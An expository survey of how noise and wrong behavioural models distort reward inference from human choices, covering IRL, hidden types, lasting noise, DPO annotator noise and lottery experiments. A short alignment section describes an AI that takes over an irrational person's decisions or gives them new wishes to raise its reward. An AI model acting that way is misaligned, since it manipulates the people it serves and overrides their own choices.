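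A rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, which makes their reward hard to infer. In a driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they wanted to go fast. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner had to choose between four rewards. Its average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward) was 0.69 for a horizon of three steps, 0.82 for five and 1.383 for seven. Giving all four rewards equal probability would score 1.386, so the learner gained almost no information from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

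The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When it modelled biased people as softmax agents, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In a gridworld with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, a short-sighted person heads for the small one because they don't look far enough ahead to see the other. A learner that assumes the person is a softmax agent infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

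Part of the damage probably comes from how little noise the learner assumed. At its noise scale of 0.1, a person should almost never choose an action one unit worse than the best, so a few such choices by a biased person become overwhelming evidence for the wrong reward. A larger noise scale would have weakened the learner's conclusions and might have prevented the worst errors.

The learner often inferred the reward well if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Chan and colleagues also made it confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor, and it still did much better than with the softmax model. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, because the learner considered only a short list of candidate rewards, none of which contained a large hidden shaping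 term.

### Many explanations for one policy

Behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and the model of behaviour, so a learner can't avoid the harm of a wrong model just by inferring the two together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy, p(R), and has to split it into p and R.

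Any reward fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that always work:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy out of habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always maximises their immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always minimises their immediate reward.

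The log-policy estimate for the slipping agent is a noisy version of the second explanation. The third uses a more general trick. If we reverse the sign of any reward and make the planner do the opposite, the policy stays the same.

Watching the person in more environments helps with the ambiguity from reward shaping, but not with this one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the person's policy in every situation, and all these explanations still fit. An AI that acts on one of them may do great harm, because whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

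Learners often deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any explanation produces the policy once we apply the planner to the reward, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three extreme explanations, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be.
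3. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so the opposite of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one.
4. An explanation that people would accept has to specify their biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and for wine. It is therefore more complex than the extreme explanations.

The first three steps are proved, assuming a programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it. The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple. A learner that confused the two would give people the opposite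 of what they want.

The reversed explanation needn't be more complex, because a program that minimises reward needs no more code than one that maximises it. Any difference in length depends on the programming language. Even a small difference could matter under a common rule that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of code. Ten extra bits would make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely. More observations can't add to this penalty, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

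Other measures of simplicity fail too. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the explanation that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, because that program only has to run the policy. Asking for a simple reward favours the same explanation, since its reward is the simplest possible, and asking for a simple planner lets in the other two extreme explanations. We could require the reward and the planner to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an explanation could then use habit in some states and an artificial reward in others.

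### What can rule out the wrong explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation can't supply. People constantly judge each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. In IRL, softmax, uniform slips and anchor actions all serve as normative assumptions. Even the test that doubles the stakes to separate slips from preference shocks assumes that people want the money.

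This reply works only if the assumptions are close to the truth. A 2019 study by Shah and colleagues tried to relax them by starting with an almost rational planner and adjusting it to fit people's behaviour. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their deep-learning planner.

Partial knowledge of the procedure can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, so she stays in and they compare cards. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she looks at the cards or at Bob,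 and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

We would still have to know what the parts of the program mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no variable names. Similarly, a log of a robot's intended actions shows when the robot slipped while trying to go right, but we have to assume that the actions it intended fit its preferences.

Asking people what they want gives useful evidence if we assume they are sincere and know their own minds. Otherwise their answers are more behaviour to explain, and a person who acts from habit would give the same answers as one who acts from preference. Answers about values can also change with the order of the questions. When Reddy and colleagues inferred players' beliefs from known goals, they similarly assumed that people playing Lunar Lander want to land.

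### Consequences for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and one proposal is to use IRL to infer this from people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more powerful IRL methods can't infer what people want without built-in normative assumptions. Skalse and Abate see their results as a serious challenge to the proposal. They recommend that researchers examine inferred rewards carefully, combine behaviour with other kinds of data, and train AI systems in ways that allow for errors in the reward. They are less concerned about using IRL to teach a machine a skill, where the inferred reward only has to produce good behaviour.

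Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They consider their own worst case unlikely in practice, and they take their other results to suggest that better models of people will bring better rewards. They do write that the approach seems "ill-fated" if small errors in the model can lead to catastrophic errors in the reward, since nobody will have a perfect model. They also warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions don't hold could get a catastrophically wrong answer without noticing.

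An AI might also try to control or change the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising the reward of somebody it considers irrational can achieve more reward by taking over their decisions than by leaving them alone. It might even gain by giving a rational person new wishes. Suppose it assigns a 1 per cent chance to the new wishes counting as what the person really wants. If they are easy to satisfy and satisfying them hardly interferes with the old ones, adding them raises the expected reward.

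The noise model affects how often an AI would intervene. Forcing the agent to take the best action helps it if its other actions are errors, but hurts it if they come from preference shocks. An AI that mistook preference shocks for errors would make the agent worse off each time it corrected an action.

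## Noise that persists, varies between states or has a hidden cause

So far, the noise has been independent from step to step and equally strong in every state. Real behaviour often doesn't fit this pattern. People keep their tastes and habits from one day to the next, take more care in some states than in others, and react to things the learner can't see.

### Different people or one undecided person

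Suppose half of a population always turns left at a junction and the other half always turns right. With one observation per person, 50 per cent of the turns are to the left, just as if everybody tossed a coin, so a softmax learner infers that nobody has a preference. A second observation per person distinguishes the two cases, because the chance that a person turns left both times is 0.5 in the divided population and 0.25 among coin-tossers.

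Pooling leads to wrong predictions even if tastes are less extreme. Suppose half the people turn left 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, and the variation in each person's choices comes from preference shocks with σ = 1. If the choice has no later consequences, each group prefers its usual direction by log 9, or 2.2 units. A penalty of 1 unit for turning left then lowers the overall share of left turns from 50 to 40 per cent. A learner that pools the two groups infers that everyone is indifferent and predicts a fall to 27 per cent.

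Two observations show that a person's choices are linked, but not how. All four of these processes produce 50 per cent left turns:

| Process | Left, left | Left, left, left | Left, left, right | Left, right, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Half turn left 90% of the time, half 10% | 41% | 36.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 39% always turn left, the rest 18% of the time | 41% | 39.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
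| Everyone repeats their last turn 82% of the time | 41% | 33.6% | 7.4% | 1.6% |

The last three rows give the same probabilities for pairs of turns, but a third observation is enough to distinguish them. If people differ but have no habits, the order of their turns doesn't matter, so "left, left, right" is as common as "left, right, left". If they have habits, "left, left, right" is more common because it contains one change of direction instead of two.

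Economists call such groups hidden types and repeated observations of the same people panel data. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) gives conditions under which panel data determine the share of each type and its choice probabilities, without assuming softmax or any other formula. Their 2006 working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, starts from a result by Hall and Zhou for two types in unchanging circumstances, where three is the smallest number of observations per person that suffices. With T observations of a choice between two actions, the learner gets 2^T − 1 independent frequencies, each of which gives one equation. The 2T + 1 unknowns are the share of one type and each type's chance of turning left in each period. Two observations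 therefore give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, while three give 7 equations for 7 unknowns.

A learner can find more types when circumstances change. With three observations per person, it can separate about as many types as there are states, if the types respond differently to the states. Rain that lowered everyone's chance of turning left by ten percentage points wouldn't help it find a third type. The theorem also assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step. The agent in O'Briant's grid can't jump across the grid, so the theorem can't be used to work out how many types a learner could find there.

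If a person's last action affects the next one, or the types face different transition probabilities, Kasahara and Shimotsu require six periods of data. They select the records in which a person is in the same state and takes the same action in periods 1, 3 and 5. What the person does in periods 2, 4 and 6 then depends only on their type and these fixed states and actions, so those periods serve as three separate observations.

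To estimate the types, a program can start with a guess at each type's choice probabilities. It then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, re-estimates the choice probabilities using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If one type turns left 90 per cent of the time, the other turns left 10 per cent of the time, and the two are equally common, somebody who turned left, left and right has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first type.

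Hidden types make estimation require more computation, because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each one. Estimators built on the Hotz-Miller inversion avoid most of this computation by calculating values from choice frequencies. Economists thought these estimators couldn't handle hidden types, because nobody observes each type's choice frequencies. *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007) showed that they could, and that they could also handle hidden conditions that change over time, such as a spell of bad health.

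This gives the learner a policy for each type. Inferring a reward from each policy involves the same ambiguities as for a single agent.

### Mistakes that last

A few types can't describe a population in which everyone has their own quirks. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the learner knows the reward and can't revise it, a softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because its predictions depend only on the present state.

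Laidlaw and Dragan instead suppose that a person draws a whole policy once and keeps it. The probability of a policy π is proportional to

exp(J(π)/σ) × (a starting weight)

where J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward. The starting weight depends on a number α, and a small α favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies, and so the prediction for the next day.

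The calculation is easy for somebody who repeatedly walks round an obstacle when both ways are equally long. The reward then makes no difference. After k trips round the right-hand side and none round the left, the chance of going right next time is

(k + α)/(k + 2α)

With α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan use in their experiments, this is 86 per cent after one trip and 95 per cent after four. A softmax model would stay at 50 per cent. Larger problems have too many policies for an exact calculation, so they train a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy.

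They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The learner was given the reward and had to predict a player's next action from that player's earlier ones. In all three kitchens the softmax model did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other recorded players, although it had only a single game of less than three minutes to learn about each player.

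Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if softmax can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, a learner that relies on softmax can't infer the correct reward. This is too strong as a general claim, because Skalse and Abate showed that a Boltzmann (softmax) learner finds the best policy for some agents that don't follow softmax. But it holds for the walker, since a softmax learner that wasn't given the reward would infer that route A was better.

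They expect their model to improve reward inference too, but leave this to future work. I would be cautious about it.

If someone chooses route A once and then takes it for a hundred mornings without reconsidering, a softmax learner treats that one decision as a hundred. Observing more mornings won't show whether the person likes route A or merely fell into the habit of taking it. Observing the same person in several new places would be more useful, because a preference for quiet streets, say, should show up in most of them, while accidental habits should differ from place to place.

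### Care that looks like preference

Suppose a pedestrian can wait or cross at a busy road and in a quiet street, and waiting is worth 1 unit more than crossing in both places. The pedestrian concentrates at the road, so the noise scale σ is 0.5 there and 2 in the street. The pedestrian then waits 88 per cent of the time at the road and 62 per cent in the street. A learner that assumes σ = 1 everywhere infers value gaps of 2 and 0.5, which makes the preference for waiting appear four times as strong at the road as in the street.

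When noise varies between states, the choice frequencies in each state determine only the value gap divided by the local noise scale σ. A wrong σ can therefore distort comparisons between states as well as change the unit of reward.

The error can also spread to other states. Suppose each place now offers two equally good actions. As in the room with two doors, the second action is worth an extra σ ln 2 to an agent with preference shocks, which is 1.39 in the street and 0.35 at the road. With β = 0.95, the agent will act as if going to the street earned an extra reward of 0.99, and a learner that assumes equal noise scales will infer that reward.

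On the five-by-five grid, giving each cell its own noise scale adds 25 unknowns to a problem that already has too few equations. A second environment could compensate if each cell's noise scale is the same in both. It gives 125 equations for 50 state values and 25 noise scales, though one overall scale always remains undetermined. A known penalty also works, but the learner has to apply it in every state whose noise scale it is trying to infer.

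The same difficulty arises when people compare answers written by a language model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) models the appeal of each answer as its reward plus a Gumbel shock whose scale depends on the prompt. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, it may be slightly better, or it may be much better but written for a prompt so unclear that people often disagree.

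Khorasani and colleagues prove when known margins would be enough to determine the noise scale. A margin is a known amount of reward that the model subtracts from the difference between two answers' rewards before dividing by the noise scale. The result is a score. Suppose we have scores for A against B, B against C, and A against C, each with a margin of 1. If we add the first two scores and subtract the third, the rewards cancel and leave −1 divided by the noise scale, so a total of −0.5 means the scale is 2.

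With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the same sum is zero whatever the scale. Giving A two extra points of reward and B one would produce these margins, so the learner can't distinguish them from rewards. By the theorem, the scores determine the noise scale if and only if no such set of extra points exists. The test with a known penalty meets this condition because it compares the same two options with a margin of 0 and then 0.2, and no fixed number of extra points can produce both.

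Real annotators choose between answers instead of scoring them, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers, which can't determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit a single function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and they warn that it may reflect errors in their own models as well as the annotators' uncertainty. Their best method beat standard training in 65 to 68 per cent of comparisons on two sets of prompts, with another reward model as the judge. This result is good for training language models but is weak evidence about the annotators' noise, partly because the method also corrects for answer length.

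Making a wrong assumption about where errors occur can be worse than making no assumption. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests a method that filters out suspicious labels on the assumption that errors are uniform. When the simulated teachers' errors depended on what they were comparing, methods without a filter did better than this one in most settings.

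*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes to separate how carefully people choose from what they prefer by watching several people who want the same thing. The model multiplies two weighted sums of a state's features, one for the reward and one for the person's care. The learner can't tell which sum is which from one person's behaviour, so it needs several people to identify the reward as the sum they all share.

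This depends heavily on the weighted sums. If care can vary freely between states, people make the same one-off choices in a state where everybody takes twice as much care as in a state where twice as much is at stake, so the learner cannot tell the two apart by watching more people. Lerner did not run the planned experiments and reports only a preliminary check on a grid with simulated behaviour.

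### When the shape of the shocks is unknown

The learner may also be wrong about the distribution of the shocks. Suppose an agent makes one-off choices between two actions and takes the better one 73 per cent of the time in one state, 88 per cent in another and 99.9 per cent in a third. Taking the value gap in the 73 per cent state as 1, the learner infers these gaps:

| Distribution of the difference between the two shocks | 73% | 88% | 99.9% |
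|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (from Gumbel shocks) | 1 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Cauchy, which often produces huge values | 1 | 2.9 | 361 |

Logistic and normal shocks give similar answers unless the agent is almost certain to choose one action. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case, but the choices can't rule it out. If the learner knows only that the distribution is the same in every state, it can rank the value gaps but say little about their sizes. In a 2014 paper, Andriy Norets and Xun Tang studied sequential problems with two actions, including Harold Zurcher's, without assuming a distribution for the shocks. Without that assumption, the rewards are only partially identified.

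An experimenter who can pay the agent can find the distribution. If a payment of m raises the value gap from g to g + m, the experimenter can increase m in small steps and record how often the agent takes the better-paid action. The resulting curve shows the shape of the distribution, in units of money.

### A wind that the learner can't see

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how a lasting disturbance misleads a learner, using the example of a quadcopter pilot trying to fly along a straight line in a gusty wind. The learner has a record of the craft's positions and movements but not of the wind. A gust that pushed the craft to the right a moment ago may still be pushing it that way. In the record, being too far right is therefore correlated with moving further right, even though the pilot is steering left.

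Suppose the craft is at distance s from the line, and at each step the pilot tries to correct half of that distance. Each gust u has variance 1, is independent of the others and lasts for two steps. The recorded movement is

−0.5s + (the present gust) + (the previous gust)

The previous gust affects both the craft's current position and its recorded movement. In the long run, the variance of the position is 4, and its covariance with the recorded movement is −1. A learner that fits a straight line to the record therefore gets a slope of −1/4 and infers that the pilot corrects only a quarter of each deviation.

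Economists handle such problems with an instrument, a variable that affects the position but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance. The craft's position one step earlier qualifies because it influences the present position but was settled before either gust began. The learner divides the covariance between the earlier position and the present movement (−1.5) by the covariance between the earlier and present positions (3) and gets −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

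Swamy and colleagues extend this to nonlinear policies. If a simulator is available, the learner first imitates the recorded behaviour, including the effects of the gusts. It runs this imitation in the simulator to generate a new present state from each earlier one, then fits a policy that predicts the recorded actions from the simulated states. Those states contain new gusts, unrelated to the ones in the recorded actions. Without a simulator, a second program learns to predict the learner's errors from the earlier state, and the learner adjusts its policy until the earlier state no longer helps predict them.

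In three simulated control tasks, including a modified Lunar Lander, both methods came closer to the expert's policy than ordinary imitation did. Comparing the two kinds of estimate also tests for hidden disturbances. If the estimates still differ with plenty of data, something unseen is probably affecting both states and actions, and its influence is strongest in the states where the estimates differ most.

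The pilot in this model doesn't feel the gusts. Suppose instead that the pilot feels the wind and steers against it, cancelling half of its force, and that the record contains the pilot's commands. The craft then drifts right while the pilot steers left against the same wind. A straight-line fit now gives a correction of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the error has changed direction. The earlier position still gives 0.5. (A pilot who cancelled the wind completely would stay on the line, and a learner might mistake the constant steering for preference shocks.)

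If gusts last longer, the learner has to use a position from further back, which predicts the present one less well. Swamy and colleagues show that their guarantee on the learner's performance weakens as a result. Wind that fades gradually is a harder case, because no earlier position is completely unaffected by it. Suppose the wind loses a tenth of its strength at each step, and the record again shows the craft's movements. As the learner uses earlier positions, its estimate of the pilot's correction approaches 0.1, which is the rate at which the wind fades and does not depend on the pilot.

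Even a perfect instrument gives the learner only the pilot's policy, which is what the pilot would do on average if somebody placed the craft at a given distance from the line. To infer the reward, the learner also needs to know how the craft responds to the controls and how far ahead the pilot plans. If the pilot treats each correction as a single push with steady noise, correcting half of the deviation implies an effort cost r of 1. The biased estimates of 0.25 and 0.75 would instead imply r = 3 and r = 1/3, respectively.

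Swamy and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy is deterministic, so the learner can't infer value gaps from how often the expert chooses each action. On a grid, the learner would have only the inequalities that define a cone of rewards. Their method doesn't carry over directly to a grid anyway, because it adds the disturbance to the action, which isn't possible with discrete actions such as "left". A pilot who feels a lasting wind will also plan for it. The wind is then part of the state, and the learner has to estimate how it changes and how the pilot responds to it before inferring the pilot's preferences.

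## Repeated choices and response times in experiments with people

A person's true rewards are unknown, unlike those of a simulated agent. Researchers who suspect that noise has been mistaken for a preference therefore usually measure the same preference in two ways and check whether the results agree.

Several experiments had found that people who do worse on reasoning tests are more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that these people only make more mistakes, and that the experiments made those mistakes look like risk aversion.

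### Menus of lotteries

Such experiments typically offer people a menu of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the first menu that Andersson and colleagues used, each of the ten rows offered two lotteries settled by a coin toss. The safer one always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 in the first row, and its larger prize rose row by row to 220. Someone who makes no mistakes starts with the safer lottery, switches to the riskier one at some point and never switches back. The more safe choices they make, the more risk-averse they appear.

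A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payment. This is 40 crowns for the safer lottery, and 32.5, 37.5 and 42.5 for the riskier one in the first three rows, so they switch in the third row, after two safe choices. Now suppose another risk-neutral person picks at random with probability e in each row. Mistakes can remove a safe choice in two rows but add one in eight, so on average this person makes

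2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e

safe choices. With e = 0.4 that is 3.2, which looks like risk aversion.

If someone would make s safe choices without mistakes, mistakes change that number to s + (5 − s)e on average, which is closer to five. The second menu had different prizes, which moved the switching point further down. A person with the average risk aversion that Andersson and colleagues estimated would make three safe choices in the first menu and six in the second. With e = 0.4, these become 3.8 and 5.6, so the same person seems more cautious than they are in the first menu and less cautious than they are in the second.

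Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the first experiment, and 1,396 of them returned for the second a year later. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 pattern puzzles. According to the 2013 working paper, people who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices in the first menu (a correlation of −0.073) and more in the second (0.114). The correlations also had opposite signs among the 905 people whose answers to both menus were usable. If reasoning ability were really correlated with a taste for risk, the sign should have been the same in both menus.

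The correlations are weak, but preferences can't easily explain the reversal. Random mistakes could explain it, but people who find the task hard may instead like to switch near the middle of any list, which would also pull their counts towards five.

Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model to both menus together. When they assumed equal noise for everyone, better puzzle solvers seemed slightly less risk-averse. When they let the noise vary with the puzzle score, this effect halved and was no longer statistically significant, and the noise clearly fell as the score rose. This is weaker evidence than the reversal, because the original effect was only borderline significant. Noise can also hide a preference. Older people chose more noisily than younger people, and their lower risk aversion showed up only when the model allowed for this.

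A similar check on trajectories would need the same agent in two layouts, one where random moves rarely lead to a certain cell and one where they often do. If the inferred reward for that cell is higher in the second layout, random moves are probably inflating it.

### One frequency for two attitudes to risk

Modelling the noise helps only if different preferences lead to different choice frequencies. Apesteguia and Ballester prove in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that different preferences often lead to the same choice frequencies in the most common model of risky choice, which adds an independent shock to each option's expected utility.

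In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The utility of m dollars is

m^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where ρ measures risk aversion (at ρ = 1 the formula becomes log m). Someone with ρ below about 0.19 prefers the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5. One would expect people with a higher ρ to take the gamble less often. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, this is true only up to a point:

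| Risk aversion ρ | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Takes the gamble, with shocks to utility | Takes the gamble, with noise in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 36% |
| 1.15 | $1.37 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% | 1% |

A learner who sees somebody take the gamble 24.5 per cent of the time can't tell whether ρ is 0.5 or 1.15. A person with ρ = 0.5 would swap the gamble for any sure amount above $2.80, and a person with ρ = 1.15 would swap it for any sure amount above $1.37.

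The predicted frequency of taking the gamble falls until ρ = 0.75 and then rises, because a large ρ flattens the utility function. The gap in utility between the two options is 1.27 at ρ = 0.75 but only 0.22 at ρ = 5, while the shocks stay the same size, so a very risk-averse person seems to choose almost at random. If somebody takes the gamble only 10 per cent of the time, no value of ρ fits, and the best estimate is 0.75 however risk-averse they are. Reducing the noise scale would allow a better fit, but the predicted frequency would still be lowest at ρ = 0.75.

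Larger payments make this worse. Multiplying all the amounts by 100 lowers the turning point to about 0.34. Writing the same payments in cents has the same effect if the shocks have scale 1 in the new units. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as payments grow, the turning point approaches the value of ρ at which the person is indifferent, which is 0.19 here.

They recommend adding the noise to ρ instead, so that a person's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next. In the last column of the table, which adds logistic noise of scale 1 to ρ, the frequency falls with each row. But a person modelled this way never picks an option that is worse at every ρ, so the model cannot account for simple mistakes.

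In data from 253 people, the usual model estimated an average ρ of 0.66 and the recommended model estimated 0.75. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The differences are in the direction the theorem predicts, although nobody knows these people's true ρ. The same problem can arise when a learner estimates impatience, but the two models' estimates of impatience were almost identical (0.27 and 0.26).

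Apesteguia and Ballester note that their results may matter for dynamic discrete choice, where models usually add random shocks to expected utility. In one-off choices, the weights in a reward built from weighted features are safe to estimate, because the difference in value between two options changes at a constant rate with each weight. Parameters that control the reward's curvature or discounting can cause problems. Before estimating such a parameter from trajectories, a learner can compute the differences in Q between actions over the parameter's plausible range and check whether any of them switches between rising and falling.

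### Choices and stated values

Since the 1970s, researchers have also compared what people choose with how they value each option. Many people choose a lottery with a good chance of a moderate prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then state a higher price for the second. Psychologists who study these "preference reversals" usually conclude that people construct their preferences during the task and have no stable ones.

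In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that stable preferences can produce the same pattern if choices and stated values are noisy to different degrees. Suppose somebody always values a coin toss for $30 at $15. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in their choices and $1 in their stated values. If we offer them $14 instead of the coin toss, they take it 40 per cent of the time but state a value below $14 only 16 per cent of the time, so they seem more cautious when they choose. If we offer $16, the figures are 60 and 84 per cent, so they seem more cautious when they state values.

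If the noise is symmetric, each person's two probabilities must lie on the same side of 50 per cent. O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which pairs of percentages a whole population could then produce, under increasingly strong assumptions. They compare these sets with the results of 323 earlier experiments and of 424 newer ones in which the same people chose and stated values:

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Share of all possible results allowed | Earlier experiments that reject them | Newer experiments that reject them |
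|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 3/4 | 3% | 0% |
| The noise is also independent of preferences | 2/3 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences are also symmetric around their mean | 1/2 | 20% | 12% |
| Choices and values have identical noise | Only equal percentages | 67% | 55% |

Earlier researchers used the test in the last row. Most of the apparent evidence against stable preferences therefore depends on assuming that both kinds of answer are equally noisy, and there was little reason to believe this.

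A test can't detect much if half or more of all possible results would pass it. O'Donoghue and colleagues had linked answers from the same people, so by assuming normal distributions they could estimate the average preference behind the choices and the average behind the stated values. In about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments, they rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal. The differences had no consistent direction, since choices were more cautious than stated values in only about half of the groups. The rejections might also come from the assumption of normality, because the stated values were visibly skewed.

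Their model implies that linking two noisy records can mislead. Suppose the average person values the coin toss at $12, and we offer $14 instead of the toss to people who said it was worth exactly $14. More than half of them should take the money, rather than the half we might expect, because many said $14 due to noise and really value the toss at less.

To apply this to trajectories, a researcher could record a driver's routes and also ask how many minutes of delay would make the driver indifferent between two of them. If the recorded routes and the stated delays implied different preferences, that wouldn't show that the driver's preferences had changed. The researcher would first need to estimate the noise in each measure, which requires repeated observations of both.

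### Asking again straight away

In most experiments that repeat a question, the repeats are far apart. Someone who answers differently the second time may be in a different mood or have forgotten their first answer. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also repeated questions in a row and told people in advance that the questions would be repeated. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question.

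People who answered each question three times seemed to vary their answers on purpose, according to *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), which develops a theory of such behaviour. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Dwenger and colleagues in which many people chose a lottery between two options instead of picking one.

This is hard to reconcile with expected utility. If an experimenter pays out one of three answers at random, choosing A twice and B once is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A, and its expected utility can't exceed that of the better option. People might still want the lottery because they aren't sure which option they prefer and want to hedge, or because they expect to regret a firm choice. The entropy bonus in maximum causal entropy IRL, which Rawat and Rust found psychologically odd, may therefore describe some people.

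The standard model draws new preference shocks at every choice, even when choices are a few seconds apart, so varied answers alone don't prove that people want variety. If each answer is A with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that three answers are not all the same is 3p(1 − p), which is at most 75 per cent. Only a rate above that shows that people must be coordinating their answers. At lower rates, the case for deliberate randomising rests on the implausibility of anyone's tastes changing several times in a minute.

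Later experiments disagree about the cause. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the finding and report that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. People varied their answers more when the most striking features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different lotteries. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the main explanations for choosing mixtures. Ordinary random choice accounted for most of the mixtures, and a real preference for mixing accounted for only a small share.

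Repeating a decision on a trajectory means putting the agent back in the same state, with the same time left and the same history. An agent that revisits a cell by chance doesn't meet these conditions if it remembers what it did before. A researcher could also add an action that tosses a coin between two moves. An agent that has already seen its preference shocks has little use for the coin, because it knows which move it prefers at that moment. An agent that likes randomness might even pay a small fee for it. (The standard model would give the coin a shock of its own, so the learner would have to look for more use of it than that shock predicts.)

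### The time a choice takes

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern to infer preferences without knowing the distribution of the noise.

Choice frequencies alone can't separate preferences from noise. Suppose somebody prefers x to y by 1 unit on average, but noise lowers the gap by 1.5 units 60 per cent of the time and raises it by 2.25 units the rest of the time. The noise averages zero, yet the person chooses y 60 per cent of the time, when the gap is −0.5. A learner who assumed symmetric noise would infer that the person prefers y. Response times would give the learner reason to doubt this, because the choices of y would be slow, while the choices of x, where the gap is 3.25, would be fast.

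The condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give is easy to check by counting how often the person has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the person has chosen x at least as often as the other option within every time limit, and more often within some, they prefer x on average.

The proof assumes that the noise averages zero and that a wider gap always means a faster choice. A choice of x within t seconds then means that the gap was above some level z, and a choice of y within t seconds means that it was below −z. If x is chosen within t seconds at least as often as y for every t, then gaps above z are at least as common as gaps below −z for every z. The average gap therefore can't be negative, and since the noise averages zero, the average gap is the true preference.

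In the example with skewed noise, x is ahead among the fast choices but y is ahead overall. The condition holds for neither option, so the learner should draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a learner can infer more from response times under stronger assumptions. If the noise is symmetric, it can infer preferences between options it never saw the person compare. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, it can predict how often the person will choose each option in those unseen comparisons.

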